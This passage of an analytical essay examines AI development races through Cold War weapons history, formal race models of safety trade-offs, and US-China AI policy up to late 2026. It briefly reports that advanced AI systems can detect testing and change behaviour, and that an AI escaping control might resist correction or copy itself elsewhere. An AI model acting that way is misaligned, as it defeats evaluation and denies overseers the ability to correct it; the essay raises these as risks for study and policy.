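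Nedelin sat on a chair close to the rocket, and dozens of people with no work to do there stood nearby. About half an hour before the launch, an error in resetting the controls started the upper stage's engine, and its flame burned into the full tanks below. The explosion killed Nedelin and, by most counts, between 70 and 130 other people. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and did not publicly admit the truth until 1989. An inquiry under Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader, found that the managers had ignored safety rules but punished nobody.

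The attempt to save weeks delayed the R-16's first flight by more than three months, to February 1961, and killed many of the people who knew the missile best. Two weeks after the explosion, Kennedy won an election in which he had accused Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles.

At Windscale and on the launch pad, people gave up specific precautions to save time. These two cases cannot show how much danger haste adds on average, because careful programmes also have accidents and some hurried ones avoid disaster.

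### Whether the bomb could ignite the air

The physicists of the Manhattan Project were also in a hurry, but they stopped to check whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

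Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, worked out that this was practically impossible. A nuclear fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it as radiation. Teller and two colleagues later compared the two more carefully at Los Alamos, using assumptions that deliberately exaggerated the danger, and found the losses were always greater than the gains. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but even at about a hundred billion degrees, far hotter than an atomic bomb would make the air, the losses were 1.6 times the gains. They finished their formal report in August 1946, a year after the first explosions, and recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

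Compton later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending human life. In a 1959 interview he put the highest acceptable risk at about three in a million, although Bethe insisted that there had never been any real danger. If Compton's figure is right, he would have refused a risk more than thirty thousand times smaller than the 10 per cent or more that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn officials might accept in an AI race.

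In 1954 the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to explode with the force of about six million tonnes of TNT. The force was equal to fifteen million tonnes, because the designers had wrongly thought that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. The fallout made Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one of the fishermen died.

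AI developers have no calculation like the comparison of energy gains and losses that settled Teller's question. They rely mainly on testing. Rendall and colleagues call present assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often wrong, and add that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

### What a handful of famous cases can prove

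These cases are famous because something went wrong. If governments had assessed fifty rival weapons programmes during the century and judged forty correctly, historians would still write most of their books about the other ten, and readers of those books would think governments were nearly always wrong. Belfield presents his two cases as a warning to check, and does not claim that most races rest on a mistake. The number of overestimates, underestimates and accidents described here depends on who picked the cases, so it cannot show how often each happens.

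Even if we knew how often governments misjudge their rivals, we would not know whether to race, because overestimating a rival and underestimating one do different harm. If Germany had been building a bomb in 1942, an Allied decision to wait could have been catastrophic. People who favour racing can say the same of AI, and they may add that a government can survive wasting money on a race that never existed. But this assumes the government would lose only money. If hurrying raises the chance of losing control of AI, an unnecessary race could also end in disaster.

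The cases are more useful for showing what evidence settled the question. A bomb programme needs enormous factories, and missiles need launch sites, so investigators and satellites could eventually find them or establish that there were none. They had much more trouble tracking the spread of knowledge and identifying weapons laboratories that looked civilian. The truth came from radioactive dust in 1949 and from a defector in the 1980s, both times after the rival had succeeded.

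AI development is partly visible and partly hidden. A large data centre is visible from space, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they would planes or missiles, and a better training method might fit in a short document. Belfield suggests watching where rivals put their compute, how much their governments spend and whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing. Such evidence might show that a rival had started a huge programme, but it would be less likely to show that the rival had found a method that didn't need one.

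### How a mistaken race becomes permanent

Matthew Rendall, in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) and its summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, tries to explain why governments built nuclear weapons and never got rid of them. By his account, when the bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies, alliances and careers depended on the weapons, which made them hard to give up. Students of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows enough about its dangers to agree that it needs controlling.

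The chief attempt at control was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to hand atomic energy to an international agency but keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of earlier studies, cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States offer its adversaries a deal once it is clearly winning. The review also notes that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive, so a shock can briefly make agreement easier.

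Rendall thinks that countries have kept nuclear weapons partly because people believe they make major wars rarer, even though a nuclear war would be far worse. Rendall argues that each generation has a reason to keep accepting its share of the risk, because the danger in any one year looks small and politicians can leave it to their successors. But small risks add up. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The yearly figure is invented, and if the risk fell steadily, the total might stay much lower.

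Rendall is less sure that this applies to AI. Alignment may be a long and messy process, and a system that is aligned today may not stay aligned, so he doubts the common view that the worst will be over once developers align superintelligence. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which makes the ladder explode and kill everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. A company that cares mostly about the near future may always be tempted to climb one more rung.

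Misjudging a rival would be much more serious if the resulting race were hard to stop. The Americans learned in 1944 that Germany had no bomb and in 1961 that the Soviet Union had no lead in missiles, but both times they kept building their own weapons. A government that began an AI race by mistake might find it just as hard to stop once companies, investors and armed forces had come to depend on it.

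### Where AI differs

Governments controlled these earlier weapons programmes. Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with an order, and Truman could have stopped work on the hydrogen bomb. But private companies develop the most advanced AI, and they compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, and argues that only money and physical limits hold them back. If a government discovered that its foreign rival was not racing, its own companies would still be racing each other. However, companies sell their models to the public, so outsiders can test the models' abilities, while American analysts could not test Soviet missiles.

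A stolen model is also ready to use, whereas the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors after Fuchs passed on his plans. A country that is years behind in AI could therefore catch up through a single theft, and its rivals' estimates of its progress could become too low much faster than they did in 1949.

The Cold War powers avoided nuclear war partly because each could destroy the other. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the same threat will not restrain a race for AGI, because a state that expects the loser to give up its sovereignty will keep racing even if it thinks catastrophe is likely. That is true only if the winner would take everything. Fearon argues that nuclear forces could survive superintelligence, which suggests the winner might not.

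The most important difference is that an AI system, unlike a bomb, might act for itself. After the Windscale fire, British engineers could close both reactors and make plutonium elsewhere, and after the Nedelin disaster, Soviet engineers could correct the missile and launch another. These accidents killed people, but the survivors were still in control and learned from them. An AI that had escaped control might resist correction or copy itself elsewhere. Developers might not get a second attempt, so in that respect loss of control would be more like the fire in the atmosphere that Teller worried about than the fire at Windscale.

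## How competition lowers the care each developer takes

A developer may give up precautions in a race even if it knows that a disaster would destroy everything it hopes to win. Precautions take time, and a team that spends too long on them may lose to a less careful one. Mathematical models of this choice show which conditions make a race more dangerous, though they cannot predict what a real company or government will do.

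### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known of these models. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

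Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.4. The winner is less able and less careful, and the chance of a disaster is 80 per cent.

A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score, so μ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, the teams usually differ in ability by far more than 1, whereas if μ is 0.1, the outcome depends almost entirely on recklessness.

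Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures how much worse it is for a team to lose the race safely than to win it safely, so a company that would go bankrupt if it came second could have a high *e* towards a competitor it likes. For a country afraid of a rival, *e* is the same quantity as *b* in the earlier formula for the harm of going slowly or hurrying.

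### How much safety the teams choose

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team can do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But its AI is now slightly more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

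**se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)**

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. The same cap applies to the formulas below. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, in a race between two teams, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the risk is 80 per cent.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. Abler teams still end up with higher scores, so a team with capability *c* wins if the other *n* − 1 teams are all less able, which has a probability of (*c*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. It again weighs a better chance of winning against a more dangerous victory, and chooses

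**s = c/(ne − e + 1)**

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, a team's safety level is *c*/*n*, its capability divided by the number of teams. When two teams compete, the winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third and the risk is about 67 per cent. With five teams, the risk is about 83 per cent.

Finally, suppose everyone knows everything. Call the gap between the leader and the second team Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses exactly that much safety:

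**s = Δ/e**

For example, if the gap is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would be worth less to it than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by losing. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the average gap is one third between two teams and one sixth between the best two of five, so the average risks are again 67 and 83 per cent.

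The table gives the average risk of disaster from these formulas when μ = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

### Why rivals, enmity and knowledge raise the risk

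More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with many rivals it seldom does, so it has less reason to be careful. If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the second team is also probably closer behind the leader in a larger field. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than recklessness. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five.

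Higher enmity gives every team more to gain from winning, so it accepts more danger to do so.

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows nothing has an ordinary chance of winning and does not want to ruin the prize by causing a disaster. Once it learns that it is weak, it may think that taking risks is its only chance of winning. But at lower enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as the 42 and 56 per cent in the table show. When *e* is 0.5 and both teams can see a gap of at least 0.5, the leader can choose full safety. If capabilities are secret, even the ablest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.67, because a rival might be just behind it.

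These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI. The teams in the model also have no way to escape the race, since they choose only once and cannot inspect each other or make a deal. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, two companies respond to each other over time and can sometimes slow down together.

### A rival that is far behind

A leader that knows it is at least *e* ahead has no reason to hurry and chooses full safety. If the gap is more than 1, the leader can be as careful as it likes, however hostile it is to the laggard's government, because the laggard cannot win even by dropping every precaution.

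Suppose that full precautions would delay a developer by twelve months, an invented figure that makes a gap of 1 equal to a year. The American lead over China, which 80,000 Hours put at six and a half months, would then be a gap of about 0.54. With *e* = 1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.54 and run a 46 per cent risk of disaster. With *e* = 0.5, it would choose full safety. North Korea could probably not match a 2025 model on its own before 2031, so it would be several years too far behind to affect the result.

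A developer's incentive to cut corners depends on how close its nearest rival is. The top American companies are closer to one another than to China, and North Korea is much further behind, so they would have the same reason to cut corners even if North Korea dropped out of the race.

The enmity in Δ/*e* is also the second team's, since that team decides whether overtaking is worth the danger. A leader can therefore take more care if its rival has less to fear from losing. One proposal for companies is a windfall clause, a promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model. If *e* is 0.4 and the gap is 0.25, the leader's safety level is 0.625. Suppose the winner promises to give half its prize to good causes, and the companies think money spent this way is 40 per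 cent as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity falls to 0.25, and the leader chooses full safety. But the winner would have to keep its promise, and Bova and colleagues admit that it might by then be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

Three things could put a distant rival back in the race.

The leader might misjudge the gap and sincerely fear a rival that is far behind, as Americans did during the missile gap scare. If *e* is 1, a leader that is 2 units ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead will choose a safety level of 0.1 and run a needless 90 per cent risk of disaster.

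A rival could close a real gap in a day by stealing the leader's model weights, or almost as quickly by finding a shortcut, such as a training method that needs a thousandth of the compute.

A leader that takes these dangers seriously might give up some safety. But as with the distant rival in the earlier formula, it should never accept an extra risk of disaster larger than the chance that these dangers will make it lose the race.

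### Luck, secrecy and the loser's mistakes

The highest score always wins in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. Their chance of victory depends on the difference between the two scores and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

**Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))**

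A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when *m* is 6, and almost certain victory when *m* is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is high, because each cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

Luck also affects whether states should want to know each other's capabilities. This knowledge will lead states to relax if they are far apart and to abandon caution if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. In their example, with an enmity of 0.9, the balance changed at *m* = 6. If AI progress depends heavily on luck, governments may therefore make a race safer by revealing their capabilities.

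Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. But the Americans could not see how many missiles he had, and a state that only suspects it is behind has good reason to take risks. Sputnik, by contrast, was visible to the whole world. It showed that the two sides were close, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite, which they did four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and did not set off a race. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

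They also suggest that most states don't try to build nuclear weapons if they know they are far behind, but that North Korea is an exception because its enmity is high enough. A weak state may therefore enter an AI race it has little hope of winning. That is a reason to watch such a state, even if the leader doesn't need to speed up.

A developer could also cause a disaster without winning the race, for example by losing control of an experiment. When Emery-Xu and colleagues counted the loser's carelessness as much as the winner's, each state took less care because it no longer controlled the whole risk. With maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, each state chose half as much safety as before.

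*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states use risky new technologies, finds, more reassuringly, that a laggard with little capability does not use such a technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap between rivals makes the race more dangerous if enmity is high. Even then, a leader that took less care could prevent the laggard's accident only if finishing sooner let it stop the laggard in time.

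### When safety rules help and when they do harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found in *To regulate or not* that a rule requiring care remedies the carelessness caused by competition only in some races. In their model, two developers must complete a series of steps. At each step, a developer can pay for safety precautions, or skip them and work *v* times as fast. A developer that always skips them has a probability *p* of a setback in which it loses everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns most, so the model shows which strategies spread.

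When the finish is near, the final prize matters much more than earnings along the way. In the main example the race takes a hundred steps and the prize is worth 10,000, while the market pays only 4 at each step and precautions cost 1. Two careful developers finish together and share the prize. Two careless ones also share it, but they get it *v* times sooner and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. The careful pair does better if 1 is greater than *v*(1 − *p*), which means

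**p > 1 − 1/v**

But care may not spread even when it would be better for both. Suppose a developer is equally likely to face a careful rival or a careless one. If it is careful, it gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. If it is careless, it gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, again *v* times sooner and with probability 1 − *p*. Care therefore pays only if 1/2 is greater than 3/2 × *v*(1 − *p*), or

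**p > 1 − 1/(3v)**

If skipping precautions makes work 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent.

| Chance of a setback | What developers do | Effect of a rule requiring care |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions, and earn more on average | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Skip precautions, though all would earn more by taking them | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Take precautions anyway | None |

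With more than two developers, a rule helps across a wider range of risks, and care no longer spreads without one, even when the risks are highest. If the finish is far away, steady earnings matter more than the prize, and developers may be too cautious. Han and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging them to take risks when setbacks are unlikely.

The table does not justify accepting a 30 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers earn. In a setback, the developers lose at most the money they would have made. Sharing the losses among all the developers did not change the thresholds when the finish was near. But a catastrophe that killed millions of people outside the race would do harm far greater than the value of the prize, so a rule would be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

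In this model, every developer competes equally with every other, which is not true of real developers. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same race on networks where each developer competes with and copies only its neighbours. Arranging the developers in a regular grid made almost no difference to how common carelessness was. But carelessness became much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few. In such a network, a regulator might influence the whole industry through a few central companies.

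*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a race game were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also reacted to what their opponent had just done. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such game, in which a safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, and the race ends at an unpredictable time, after nine rounds on average. A player two steps behind an opponent who keeps playing safe needs four unsafe moves to catch up. Players have far less at stake than a developer or a government would, but their behaviour fits the prediction that teams that know they are weak take the most risks.

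### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

A company might hurry even if it did not fear losing, because it wants its profits sooner and other people bear part of the danger. Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model of three companies. Each spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety and divides the rest between serving customers and research on more capable AI. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI reaches each new level.

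In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps its value and one also wins a prize worth three times that amount. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. At full speed, with half of all compute going to research, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and both are judgements rather than measurements.

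A company will accept another month's delay only if it removes enough danger. Gan measures this by the fall in cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole race. For a racing company the fall must be at least

**Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, κ is how strongly a month's lead affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 per cent. Under a rule that bound all three companies and maximised their joint value, a fall of only 0.25 per cent would justify a month's delay, because one of them wins the prize however fast they go.

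| Situation | Compute spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule stretches the race from 18 months to 69 and reduces the risk. Removing the reward for speed, while companies still undercount the danger from their own research, achieves 91 per cent of that reduction. If the companies already count all of that danger, removing the reward accounts for only 39 per cent. The average is 65 per cent. The two figures differ because the reward for speed and the undercounting of danger strengthen each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives every reason for speed, including the prize, three times too much weight.

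Gan set κ so that the racing companies would spend half their compute on research, which partly assumes the contest's importance. The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest explains 44 per cent of the gap on average. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, the other motives alone would lead companies to spend more than half their compute on research. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, although the questions did not assume such a rapid race. The claim that the contest causes most of the hurry is therefore convincing only to someone who already thinks the race is very dangerous.

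In this model, adding companies raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53 per cent with two to 81 per cent with four. Each new company brings its own compute, but Gan, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found in 2026 that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies also shifts those resources towards speed. People who favour merging American developers into one national project can cite these results, but the merged project might then race a foreign one just as hard.

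A single careful company achieves much less than a common rule. If one company alone adopts the rule's pace, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If a rule instead requires all three companies to spend 25 per cent of their compute on safety but does not limit speed, they also raise research to 75 per cent, and the chance falls only to about 54 per cent. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

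In Gan's model, companies would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their research findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues model a different kind of openness, which raises the risk. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are without becoming more capable themselves. Gan's model leaves out foreign governments, which could also read the published findings. North Korea could collect every new method without doing the research, which would narrow the lead that allows the leading developer to be careful.

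## What the fear of losing has done to governments and AI companies

The fear of losing to China has shaped American advice and policy on AI since at least November 2024. That month the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations to Congress, the first of which was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk. The commission expected AGI to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority rating for supplies.

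Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That is a reasonable lesson from history, but it does not show that China had such a project. Garrison Lovely complained about this gap.

### Winning as American policy

The Trump administration also spoke of a race, but while the commission had wanted the United States to reach AGI first, the administration mostly meant a contest to build the largest AI ecosystem, the one whose chips, models and standards the rest of the world uses. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, it expected the benefits to go to the country that had that ecosystem. A country can lead that contest one year and fall behind the next, so no country wins it permanently. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan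 to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan describes winning as a national security and economic imperative. The plan's introduction, which Chiang reproduces, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance while competitors race to exploit the technology.

The government came closest to the commission's idea with the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. His order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), places America in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. According to ExecutiveGov, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, invoked the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme when he announced the mission. But it uses the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to build AI for scientific research, and is not a crash programme to build AGI before China does.

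The fear had a clearer effect on regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the results as achievements. Trump scrapped the Biden administration's AI policies, called for removing rules that hinder American leadership, and in December 2025 signed an order to protect AI companies from differing state laws. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Trump might have deregulated anyway, since he has cut rules in industries where nobody talks of a race. But Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including his administration, argue that regulation would mean losing ground to competitors.

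Other decisions fit neither a race nor a concern for safety. Rendall and colleagues mention that in early 2025 the administration set out to dismiss all federal employees still on probation. These included most of the government's AI specialists, including those working on safety. The administration later loosened chip controls, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

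By June 2026, the risk that advanced models would help hackers had pushed the Trump administration some way towards oversight. Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), also credited American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained that the review framework was still secret and asked Trump to publish it.

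### The accord of September 2026

In September 2026, several AI developers and many of their staff called for a coordinated slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as replying that "[w]e are leading China, and all others", and that this would continue. They also cite a New York Times report in which he said that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to:

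- monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release, and make sure that they do not break into computer systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work.

The accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). For now the accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super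 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

An outside auditor could still be useful, because companies now do most of their own safety testing. But Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord sets no common testing method and names no common auditor. A company could choose an undemanding auditor and still keep its promise. The accord includes a general duty to fix problems, but it doesn't require a company to delay a model that fails a check.

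On the same day, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The new official term therefore covers ordinary chatbots, and American statements about leading the world in "super intelligence" may not refer to AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Chinese officials could understandably mistake such statements for a declaration that America is racing to build superintelligence.

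On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. The force will report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the force's officials met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by that date.

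According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), Trump does not share the fear of losing control of AI and maintains that nobody can put the brakes on it. iDNES.cz also reports that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that safety measures were necessary. The administration now accepts safety work that American companies can do without slowing down, but it still opposes a slowdown.

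### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Ó hÉigeartaigh found that people linked to the United States built most of the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. The story could still be true, even if Americans invented it without good evidence. Judging whether China is racing requires looking at what Chinese companies and officials do.

The best-known sign that some Chinese companies are pursuing superintelligence comes from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence. He described a route in which AI first learns to reason from human knowledge, then uses tools to act on people's behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and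 cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

Wu's speech makes it hard to argue that only Americans want to build superintelligence. But he gave it at a sales event for cloud computing, and American executives make similar speeches for similar reasons. His $53 billion is about a tenth of what OpenAI and its partners planned to spend on Stargate. Most importantly, wanting to build superintelligence doesn't mean that a company is rushing out of fear that America will finish first, or that it is following government orders.

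The Chinese government's published targets are mostly about using AI. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of users or uses in key areas by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A factory inspection system counts towards these targets as much as a frontier model does. Some of the chips and skills needed to meet them would also be useful for building superintelligence, so the policy does not rule out that the government wants to build it too.

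American investigators who regard China as a threat describe much the same priorities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that China, with support from state policy and capital, deliberately distributes open-weight models to make other countries depend on it. The committee compared the models to the cheap telephone equipment that American carriers bought from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE for years before Congress paid to remove it.

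If that is right, China is trying to win customers and influence, which fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that open-weight releases suggest states are not racing. But the releases would also make sense if China were behind in a race for superintelligence, because free models reduce what American companies can charge and so leave them less money for research.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control every layer of AI, "from Wafer to Weights". UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports the commission's finding that China's armed forces are seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that Chinese companies have used such chips remotely through data centres in countries including Malaysia. The Commerce Department has issued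 a rule meant to block that route. But the commission found that China remains well behind in computing power, largely because of American export controls.

These attempts to get chips show that China wants more advanced AI for military use. They do not show what kind of AI it wants, since chips that could train a superintelligence can also guide drones or sort intelligence data. China's hostility does not show this either. Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that the commission accuses China of spreading AI-assisted propaganda and conducting cyber operations against American infrastructure, but a government could do all of that without believing that superintelligence is near.

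On the public evidence, some Chinese companies are pursuing superintelligence, and the state is pursuing AI in general. There is much less evidence that the state is rushing to build superintelligence. A secret project might exist, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did, but a frontier project would need a large share of China's scarce chips. Signs of one would include state orders that moved chips from companies to a single laboratory, or an abrupt end to the release of open-weight models.

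### Who gains from the fear

AI companies can gain from fear of China, because a government that fears losing may buy their products, help them build data centres, excuse them from rules or shut out their foreign competitors. The commission's 2024 plan would have sent public money to leading AI and cloud companies. In March 2025, OpenAI told the government that America could lose the race if its companies had to respect copyright in their training data while Chinese companies did not. OpenAI was defending itself against copyright lawsuits from newspapers and authors at the time, so this argument would have helped it even if China had made no progress in AI.

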